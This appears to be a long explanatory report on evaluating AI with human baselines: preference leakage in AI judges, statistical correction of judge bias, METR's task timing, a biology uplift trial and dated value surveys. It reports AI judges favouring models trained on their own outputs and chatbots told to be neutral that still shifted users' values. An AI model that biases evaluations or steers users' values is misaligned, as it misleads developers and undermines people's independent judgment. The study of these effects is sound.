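Replacing people with an AI judge avoids anchored annotators but creates another kind of dependence. A developer may use one AI model to write training data for a new model, then use the same model, or a closely related one, to score the new model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge favours models trained on its data.

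In "Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-judge", researchers gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and used each model's answers to train separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The trained copies then answered questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three original models judged those answers in pairs.

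To calculate the leakage score, the researchers took two judges and looked at the win rate that each gave to each student:

excess for a student = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If each teacher gave its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be 20%. The table gives averages over the two tests.

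| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero figures in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly. They could also mean that both had the same bias, because the score measures only how far two judges differ. Telling these possibilities apart requires human verdicts.

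Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices. In this test, students picked up much less of the judge's preferences from preference labels than from full written answers.

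Style seems to explain part of the bias. The judges recognised their own students' writing with only 30% to 53% accuracy, but a small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on answers from its students, such as Vicuna, and from other models. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose its student's answer when people had preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the reverse mistake. The difference was 17.8 points. Changing the judge's prompt didn't reduce it, but adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

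### Correcting an AI judge's average

Most research on AI judges tries to make them less biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) instead accepts the bias and corrects for it with a small set of human labels. The method in its title dates from a 2023 paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. In its simplest form,

corrected average = AI's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the audited items

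Suppose an AI judge approves 60% of 20,000 chatbot answers. The project picks another 1,000 answers at random from the same source, and the AI and an unaided person judge each one separately.

| | Person approves | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI approves** | 450 | 150 |
| **AI rejects** | 50 | 350 |

On these 1,000 answers, the AI approves 60% and people approve 50%. The average human-minus-AI difference is −10 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 50%.

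Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. In slightly simpler notation, it is

p × (1 − p) / n + [d − (p − h)²] / m

Here p is the AI's approval rate, h is the human approval rate, and d is the share of items on which the AI and human labels disagree. The AI alone labels n items, and m items have both AI and human labels. In the example, d is 20%, and the corrected estimate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

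The method assumes that the audited items are a random sample and that the human label is correct. The second assumption fits preferences poorly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preference label usually has no true answer, because people can legitimately differ, and treats each label as a random draw from a population. On that view, the corrected figure estimates the share of the population that would prefer one model's answers, provided the auditors resemble that population.

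The correction also applies only to the average. It shows that the AI approves too many answers, but not which of its 12,000 approvals are wrong. A developer can use it to report a fairer win rate or to decide which category of data needs relabelling, but it doesn't correct the individual labels used to train a reward model.

### The error that remains when auditors see the AI's verdict

In the example, suppose the auditors see the AI's verdict before they judge, and adopt it on half of the items where they would have disagreed. They now approve 75 of the 150 answers that only the AI would have approved, and reject 25 of the 50 that only the auditors would have approved. People therefore appear to approve 55% of the answers, which shrinks the correction to 5 points and makes the estimate for the large set 55% when it should be 50%.

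The margin of error shrinks too, from 2.8 points to 2.1, because people and the AI now disagree less often. The project would report a range of about 53% to 57%, which is narrower than before and excludes the correct answer. In general, if auditors give way on a share c of disagreements in both directions, then

remaining error = c × (AI's average − unaided average)

This formula does not depend on the size of the audit set, so auditing 10,000 items in the same way would still give an estimate of 55%, only a more precise one. The problem can be detected only from the provenance record.

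A project that has measured how much its drafts influence judgments could try to undo the effect. If c is 0.5, the unaided figure is (55 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 50%. But the result depends on c, rising to 51.7% if c is 0.4 and falling to 47.5% if c is 0.6. Collecting the audit labels again without showing the AI's verdicts would usually be easier to defend.

### How many items to audit

If a project ignored the AI's labels and used only its human ones, the number of random items needed for a given margin of error would be at most

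1.96² × 0.25 / margin²

A margin of 3 points requires about 1,070 items. The AI's labels can reduce that number, but only slightly in the example.

| Margin of error | Human labels only | Human labels used to correct the AI's average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 300 |
| 3 points | 1,070 | 855 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 2,060 |

The number of human labels saved depends on how often people and the AI disagree. If they disagreed on only 10% of items and the errors balanced out, about 450 audited items would give a margin of 3 points. If they disagreed on 30%, with the same 10-point bias, the simple correction would need about 1,300 audited items, more than would be needed with human labels alone. Chen and colleagues describe a refined version that gives the AI's labels less weight when they are poor predictors of the human ones. In the original example, it would cut the number of audited items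 from 855 to about 680.

A team rarely knows the rate of disagreement in advance, so 1,070 labels is a sensible default. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label that the Skywork team reported, that would cost between about $110 and $750, though careful unaided work may cost more. This sample size is enough only if the judgments are independent, so it has to rise if a few people each label many items. It also gives an estimate only for the dataset as a whole. A team that wants a separate estimate for medical questions, with the same margin of error, needs about 1,070 medical questions.

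An audit of this size can't reliably detect the 0.9-point fall in accuracy in Wu's experiment, which is well inside a 3-point margin. A developer is therefore more likely to find a problem by auditing the labels for a lean towards the AI than by testing the reward model's accuracy.

### Oversampling close calls

Most items in a purely random audit are easy, but errors on close calls can do the most harm to a reward model. The project can audit extra close calls, then weight the results for easy items and close calls by their shares of the full dataset. It has to identify the close calls before anyone judges them, for example by a small difference between two reward scores, low confidence from the AI judge, or disagreement between several AI judges.

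Suppose 20% of the answers in the earlier example are close calls, and the project audits 500 of them and 500 of the rest. People's approval rate is 30 points below the AI's on close calls and 5 points below on the others. The correction is

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × (−5) = −10 points

Without the weights, the average difference would be −17.5 points, and the project would report an approval rate of 42.5%. Weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the same result as these weights and is more convenient when there are many groups.

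If people and the AI disagree on 40% of close calls and 15% of the rest, the equal split gives a margin of 4.9 points for the correction on close calls alone. Auditing 200 close calls and 800 others, in proportion to their shares of the dataset, would give 7.7 points. The equal split makes the overall correction slightly less precise, with a margin of 2.9 points instead of 2.6. A project that needs only the overall average should oversample close calls less, auditing roughly 270 of them in a sample of 1,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an algorithm for the related problem of dividing human labels between types of response to narrow the final range.

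However far it oversamples, the project still needs some apparently easy items in the audit to catch the AI's confident errors.

### Keeping the audit set out of training

The correction works because the AI's errors on the audited items are typical of its errors elsewhere. This is no longer true if the AI has learned from the audit labels. In an extreme case, an AI judge that had memorised the labels would match people on every audited item. The correction would then be zero, and the project would report the AI's 60% approval rate as if people had confirmed it.

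Audit labels can influence a model without being in its main training data. A developer may put some of them in the AI judge's prompt as examples, or try several versions of the judge and keep the one that agrees with them best. The Skywork team used its gold labels to guide its AI annotators and to help choose the best reward model, and also trained a separate reward model on them. This was a reasonable use of expensive labels, but it makes a high score on the gold set weak evidence that the system would match people's judgments on new pairs.

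A project can avoid this by dividing its unaided judgments at random before anyone looks at them. The developers use one part to write instructions, choose examples and compare versions of the AI judge. Someone outside the development team keeps the other part for the audit until the judge is final. All pairs from the same conversation should go into the same part, because a near-copy of an audited item in the judge's prompt can reveal the answer. If the developers change the judge after seeing the audit result, they need new unaided judgments to test the new version.

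## Human baselines in tests of AI capability

A capability baseline also depends on unaided people, but they have to complete whole tasks instead of judging someone else's answers. That can mean eight hours of programming without the AI tools they normally use at work. Few people want to do this, and it is harder to supervise than labeling an answer "safe" or "unsafe".

### How METR times people on its tasks

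METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses human working time as its unit of measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half of the time. They estimate it by fitting this curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

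Here t is the time that people typically take on a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

The original version had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour research problems in machine learning, and SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take seconds. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. For the other two collections, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

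These contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to deter cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other contractors. A speed bonus encourages effort, but it also rewards anyone who secretly uses AI, which makes the recordings important. METR discarded attempts in which it found banned AI tools.

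METR's instructions let contractors use their own code editors and search the web, including programming forums such as Stack Overflow. They banned Copilot, ChatGPT and all other AI tools, as well as the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and online services that require an account. The instructions explicitly allowed Google, but AI summaries are now common in search results, so the same instructions would today allow some of the AI help they were meant to exclude.

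RE-Bench was an exception because its contractors could use AI tools. They had eight hours to score as high as they could, and METR set the models' pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that AI help may have raised those scores, which would make the models look weaker. METR's baseline therefore combines people working without AI on most tasks with people who could use it on seven of the longest.

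### Failed attempts and missing times

For HCAST, METR kept the 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and used the geometric mean of their times on each task as the task's length. It left out failures because many had causes that wouldn't affect a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a contractor's lack of expertise. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to abandon a hard task early and try one more likely to earn a bonus.

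Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people attempt a task. Two finish, in two hours and eight hours, and the third gives up after ten. The geometric mean of the successful times is four hours. If METR counted the third person as needing at least ten hours, the mean would be at least 5.4 hours. A model that solves the task is credited with four hours of work, when the task may be longer than that. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

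The human times also depend on the averaging method and on who does the tasks. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a later post for METR that using the arithmetic mean would raise the average human times by about 25%, and that the most skilled engineers would be faster than the contractors.

Familiarity with the code made a much larger difference. Contractors whom METR gave some real problems from its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore treats a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

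Many of the longest tasks have no measured human time. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had successfully timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26 (METR, 2026). Random errors in these estimates should largely cancel out, but consistent overestimates or underestimates would not. According to a colleague's post, Tom Cunningham pointed out that such a bias could distort how much AI progress appeared to accelerate in 2025. METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For the most capable models, the human baseline therefore consists largely of experts' guesses about how long people would take.

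### What secret AI use would do to a time horizon

The curve depends only on the ratio of h to t, so an error in the human times carries over directly to the models' measured horizons. If secret AI help cut every human time by 30%, every model's measured horizon would also fall by 30%, and a true horizon of ten hours would be measured as seven.

If only some people cheat, the geometric mean softens the effect. Suppose a share c of the successful attempts involve AI, and each of those takes k times as long as it would have taken without help. Then

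measured horizon = true horizon × k^c

If people used AI in a quarter of the attempts and it halved their time, the measured horizon would be 16% too low. The growth rate would stay the same as long as the percentage error was equal on all tasks. But if AI saved proportionally more time on long tasks, METR would underestimate the strongest models' horizons the most, and progress would look slower than it was. AI could also help someone finish a task they would otherwise have abandoned, which would add a completion time to METR's data. If that time was long, it would partly offset the error.

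### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR's experiments with open-source developers show how quickly unaided work can become hard to collect. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a larger repeat in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the returning developers and by 4% among the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new one, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

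METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, in case METR assigned them to be done without AI.

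These choices probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. If the developer submits them all, the measured average saving will be 30%. If the developer withholds half of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, it will be 22.5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because METR randomizes only the tasks that developers submit.

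METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people who would have accepted the old rate. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason people declined. That is plausible, but pay and AI tools changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the recorded times without AI are too short, which again understates AI's benefit. The direction of other errors is less clear. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers also produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of tasks.

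METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that change. It bases its belief in a larger benefit partly on conversations with participants, but its first study showed that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable.

The selection also makes the unaided times a worse baseline, because they now come from people willing to work without AI, on tasks they don't mind doing by hand.

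### Six alternatives to METR's design

METR lists six other ways to study how AI affects developers. The table gives the main advantage and drawback of each.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept the ban on AI and keep to it | They cost more per hour and reveal little about long projects |
| Observing ordinary work through code records and AI transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI, and samples can be very large | There is no randomly chosen unaided group |
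| Questionnaires, combined with records of how people spend their time | They are cheap and can include people who refuse experiments | People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI |
| Giving everyone fixed tasks | Participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best | People may still refuse to take part, and the code may be unfamiliar |
| Testing AI agents working alone | Testers can repeat it for each new model | It doesn't measure how AI changes people's work |
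| Assigning each developer to use AI always or never | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the test needs more of them |

METR points out the problems in the last row, and the loss of precision can be severe. Its 57 developers supplied roughly 14 tasks each. If the times for one developer's tasks had a correlation of 0.3, assigning each developer to a single condition would make 800 tasks about as informative as 163 independent ones.

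Only the short experiments, the fixed tasks and the assignment of whole developers would produce new results from people working without AI. For a capability baseline, the best choice is probably to combine short sessions, good pay and fixed tasks. This gives up some realism, since METR's contractors, who didn't know the code, were many times slower than its maintainers. But everyone attempts the same work, and later testers can give the same tasks to new people. The testers should also record how many of the people they approached refused because of the ban on AI, since if most refuse, even a carefully run baseline describes an unusual group.

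### A control group without AI in a biology laboratory

An uplift study measures how much access to AI improves people's performance, so it needs a control group that actually works without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The experiment used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

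To enforce the ban, the researchers had participants work in person, in 39 four-hour sessions, on laptops and phones that the study provided. Device and network blocks kept the control group from using chatbots or seeing AI summaries in search results. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and software logged which programs and websites people used. Participants were not allowed to use email or messaging apps, or to study the tasks at home. They could read online forums but not post questions.

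In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had used AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Removing them didn't change any of the conclusions. The researchers had only participants' own reports of what they did at home in the evening. The temptation to use AI may also have grown, because the control group became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI would have helped them.

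Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The gap was largest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

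AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people succeeded that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. People with AI also tended to get further through each task's steps. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could enable.

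### How a diluted control group shrinks the effect

When people in the control group use AI, their results move towards those of the AI group and the difference between the groups shrinks. Let D be the true effect of using AI, u the share of the AI group who use it, and c the share of the control group who use it. If AI helps users in both groups equally, then

measured effect = (u − c) × D

Suppose 50% of novices can complete a task without AI and 70% can with it, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. If everyone in the AI group uses AI and a quarter of the control group secretly does too, the control group's success rate rises to 55% and the measured effect falls to 15 points. Detecting a 15-point effect with 80% power takes about 160 people per group, instead of 91 for the true effect. A trial with 91 people per group could easily miss the smaller effect, and its organisers might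 conclude that AI gives novices no real help. In a safety test, underestimating AI's effect is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer could release a model based on that conclusion.

Dilution was probably a minor problem in the laboratory trial. On the cell task, the groups differed by about 13.6 points. If the four people in the control group who admitted using AI had received its full benefit, the true effect would be only about 14.3 points. If 30% of the control group had secretly received the full benefit, it would be about 19 points. Dilution can't explain why the control group did slightly better on the core tasks, because it shrinks a benefit without reversing it. That difference was four successes against five, which is small enough for chance to explain.

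People in the AI group can also dilute the effect by ignoring the AI. In Hong's trial, use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). 40% of the group never uploaded an image for analysis. But heavier users weren't significantly more likely to succeed on the cell task, which is evidence against low use having hidden a large benefit.

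Hong and colleagues kept everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and reported the exclusion of the four as a separate check. This is better than deleting people who admit using AI, because deletion leaves in anyone who lied. It can also make the groups less comparable, since people who turned to AI may have been struggling more than the rest. A project with trustworthy estimates of u and c could divide the measured effect by their difference, but self-reports alone are rarely good enough for that.

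### The dispute over which people to compare with

Researchers disagree about whether to compare AI with people working alone, people with ordinary tools or people working with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a definition in which uplift studies compare people who have the AI with people who have "status quo tools", such as internet search. This comparison suits decisions about whether to release a model, because someone without the model would still have a search engine. But ordinary tools now include last year's chatbots, which complicates the comparison.

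Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers put too much weight on contests between a person alone and an AI alone. They think such tests steer developers towards systems that replace workers, and overlook abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI more accurate could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. They also point out that tests of whether AI could help someone build a weapon are tests of a person and an AI together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

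This is a strong argument for testing people and AI together, since most people who use AI at work can question it, correct it and decide when to ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues would still use tests of AI alone for cheap initial screening, then simulate users to improve a system's design, and save studies with real people mainly for systems close to release. They accept that these studies are slow and expensive, and that results will depend on the participants' skill with AI.

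The simulated users would be AI models trained on records of human behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues warn that these models probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety, and would not replace real participants with them in the final tests. Simulated users are even less suitable for a human baseline, because all their answers come from an AI.

### What only unaided people can show

To know what people contributed to a human-AI team's score, a tester also needs to measure how well the people and the AI each do alone. Suppose a team solves 80% of a set of problems. If the AI alone solves 80% and people alone solve 50%, the people may be doing little more than passing on the AI's answers. If each solves 65% alone, working together has helped.

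Kulveit and colleagues propose a test that includes a human baseline. They suggest giving real software problems to people alone, AI alone, people working with an AI in real time, and people who hand work to an AI and return to it later. They would also measure how well people solve other problems without help, before and after the session with AI, to see whether their skills had improved. The same comparison would also detect any loss of skill.

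A fixed unaided baseline can also reveal a gradual rise in AI's total effect. Suppose 40% of novices complete a task with internet search alone, and each of four successive models raises the rate by five points over the one before. A tester who compares each model only with its predecessor would find only five-point increases, although the fourth model raises success 20 points above the original baseline, to 60%. If the task is dangerous, testers could overlook a series of small increases whose total would have stopped a release.

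Critics usually complain that unaided baselines are artificial, since hardly anyone in some professions still works without AI. That is a good reason not to use them to predict productivity at work, but it matters less for testing whether people could catch an AI's mistakes by themselves or carry on if it became unavailable.

Prior exposure is a more serious problem. If people lose skills through relying on AI, and unaided success falls from 40% to 35%, the fourth model's effect appears to be 25 points even though the model hasn't changed. Testers therefore need to keep the earlier baseline, with its date. If they can run only two groups for a release decision, they should compare people using ordinary tools with people using the new model. They should still occasionally repeat the test without any AI.

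### What a report on a baseline should state

The STREAM checklist has three items for a test with a human baseline and two for a test without one. The table adds details readers need to judge who took part in the baseline and whether AI influenced it.

| What STREAM asks for | Details to add |
|---|---|
| Who the people were and how the testers recruited them | Their usual AI use, and how many refused to work without it |
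| Human scores, and how the test differed from the AI's | Failed or withheld tasks, and any estimates used in place of measured results |
| How the testers drew out people's best performance | Pay, time limits, permitted tools, checks on AI use, and what happened to attempts that broke the rules |
| If there is no human baseline, why it would be unsuitable or impractical | Whether the testers tried to recruit people, and what they offered |
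| If there is no human baseline, another point of comparison and an explanation of it | Whether an AI helped to produce that comparison |

Developers' reporting has been uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM and acknowledge that some of their ratings are matters of judgment.

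All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in laboratory procedures. The o3 and Opus 4 reports gave human scores for it, but the Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. That comparison showed that the new model was better, but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six chemical and biological tests and about the same on the other three.

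In one of those comparisons, as Reed and colleagues note, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. The experts had to identify every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. The format can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to choose one answer, and 44% when the test's creators later ran it on the harder version.

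## Reference collections for detecting changes in values

A dated baseline of unaided skills lets testers notice when those skills decline. Reference collections let them detect changes in values, though a changed opinion is harder to interpret than a lower test score because it may be an improvement. If a model agrees with people less than it once did, the model or the people may have changed, or the project may have collected people's answers differently.

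### Two models and two years

In this invented example, a project collected people's unaided answers to 100 yes-or-no moral questions in 2022, then asked a similar group the same questions in 2026. It also has answers from an old model and a new one. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on average.

| | Agreement with 2022 judgments | Agreement with 2026 judgments |
|---|---|---|
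| **Old model** | 80% | 70% |
| **New model** | 70% | 80% |

A developer who compares each model only with judgments from its own year finds 80% agreement both times and sees no change. Pooling the two years also hides the change, because both models average 75% agreement with the pooled judgments. The change appears only when the developer keeps the 2022 judgments separate and tests the new model against them.

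The old model's row also gives a range for how much people's answers changed. The model's answers differed from 20% of human answers in 2022 and 30% in 2026, so the share of people saying "yes" must have changed by an average of 10 to 50 percentage points per question. The project can get the exact figure by comparing the two sets of human answers directly.

The table can't show why the answers changed. People may have changed their minds after a war or a court case, and the developer may then have trained the new model on their recent judgments. Or the developer may have changed the model first, and people who talked to it every day may have shifted towards its views.

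The results in the table could even arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a third of the 2026 group copied every answer from the new model, while the rest answered as people had in 2022. Agreement with the new model would rise from 70% to 80%. If the two models gave the same answer to half of the questions, agreement with the old model would fall from 80% to 70%, exactly matching the table. This is an extreme case, since few successive models would disagree on half of a set of moral questions, but less copying could still explain part of the change.

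More frequent measurements would help. If people's answers changed in 2024 and the model's in 2025, that model can't have started the shift. But another company's chatbot might have, or the same news might have reached people quickly and the model's training data a year later.

### Where to find dated human judgments

A project can draw on four kinds of material, each with different gaps.

| Material | What it records about judgment | Whom it omits | How it ages |
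|---|---|---|---|
| Text from before late 2022 | How people argued and described things, often with no explicit verdict | People who rarely publish, and languages with little written text | It stays free of ChatGPT's influence but never covers new topics |
| Dated survey waves | Direct answers to set questions, usually without reasons | People who refuse surveys or don't speak the survey's languages well | Old answers stay valid for their date, but questions can change meaning |
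| Surveys turned into model tests | The survey's answers, in a form that can score a model | Everyone the survey omitted | Models may learn the published answers |
| Fresh unaided panels | Current verdicts, with a record of how people reached them | People who refuse supervision or won't work without AI | Members leave, remember the questions and use more AI |

The World Values Survey is the best-known source of dated answers about values. It has run seven waves since 1981, and the latest completed wave covers 66 countries and regions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Countries reuse the earlier translations of repeated questions so that the effect of a new translation isn't mistaken for a change of opinion. The survey provides a translation for any language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population. People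 from smaller language groups may have to answer in a second language.

A survey wave can include answers collected after its official end date, so a project that wants answers from before ChatGPT has to check the interview dates for each country. The seventh wave is dated 2017–2022, but the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notes that the final update, in April 2024, added data collected in India in 2023.

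The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* dates the start of the survey's eighth wave to January 2024. The European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) sets out plans for a joint European survey with the World Values Survey in 2026 and 2027. A comparison of the seventh and eighth waves will cover the arrival of chatbots, but also the aftermath of a pandemic and a period of high inflation. The next British survey will recruit people by random probability sampling, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. This should make it harder for automated respondents to sign up than in an open online survey.

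OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench turn survey answers into tests of AI models. They contain no new human judgments, and most such tests measure which country or group a model resembles at one time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) instead tests whether models capture how the answers of one country's population change from one survey wave to the next. It compares the full distribution of answers to each question, which matters because the average can stay the same while a population splits into two camps.

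*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) makes a similar distinction between matching a country's values at one time and matching how they change. Suppose support for a policy rises from 58% to 62%, and a model estimates 60% both times. The model is off by only two points on each date but misses the change entirely. The study used World Values Survey data from about 1999 to 2023 for the 40 countries with at least three waves. Two waves can show that opinion changed, but a third is needed to show whether the change later reversed.

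Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether individuals changed, which separate samples can't. The Dutch part of the World Values Survey includes repeat participants, with comparisons planned across 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to PolComm's *World Value Survey*. The change from 2012 to 2020 gives a rough idea of how quickly these people's values moved before ChatGPT. One later measurement isn't enough to attribute any acceleration to AI, but it is more informative than a comparison of separate samples.

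### Why wordfreq stopped in 2024

Wordfreq shows how a reference built from ordinary text can become impossible to renew. The project tracked how often people used words in more than 40 languages. According to 404 Media, it drew on Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit. In September 2024, news spread that the project's creator, Robyn Speer, would no longer update it.

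Language Hat's *wordfreq shuts down* quotes her statement that "Generative AI has polluted the data." She doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021. Wordfreq had always collected some spam, but she explained, in a statement transcribed by the forum user drspod, that it had been manageable and often easy to identify. Text from language models is much harder to separate from human writing.

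Speer also stopped updating wordfreq for a reason that better filtering wouldn't have fixed. In the part of her statement that Tesio copied in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, she explains that people had become defensive about anyone collecting their text, because so much of it goes into training generative AI. She didn't want to work on anything that people could confuse with generative AI or that could benefit it. Other projects that gather public text may meet the same distrust, so asking people for their judgments directly may be easier than collecting what they publish.

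The word frequencies already in wordfreq are still a useful reference for earlier language, but a poor one for values. A count can show that people mention immigration more often, but not whether they have come to support it.

### Changes in people's words

Even a collection with no AI-written text can show AI's influence, because people pick up words from chatbots. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in unscripted podcast conversations, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's wording. Its current version covers 824,634 episodes, some from as recently as April 2026.

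The researchers first identified words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", by comparing human texts with versions that GPT models had edited. To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, they then combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release but that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of them. But by the last six months of data, "delve" appeared 15% less often than the estimate in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI, and OpenAI's later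 models also used it less.

They tested the influence on individuals by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

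Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent reference point for AI. This is persuasive for vocabulary, at least among English-speaking podcasters. But it doesn't follow that people's judgments have lost their independence, since someone can learn to say "delve" from a chatbot and still disagree with it about the death penalty.

### Changes in people's values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether an even-handed conversation with a chatbot can shift people's values. Two hundred American adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas, and after each one they filled in a standard questionnaire about which values mattered to them. Before writing about the second dilemma, some talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The researchers had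 told the chatbots not to recommend an action or argue for any value.

The conversations moved people towards personal goals, such as achievement, and away from social ones. The shift relative to the control group was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the shift had almost disappeared. People also reused words and ideas from the conversations in the advice they wrote afterwards, but neither their advice nor their value profiles became detectably more alike.

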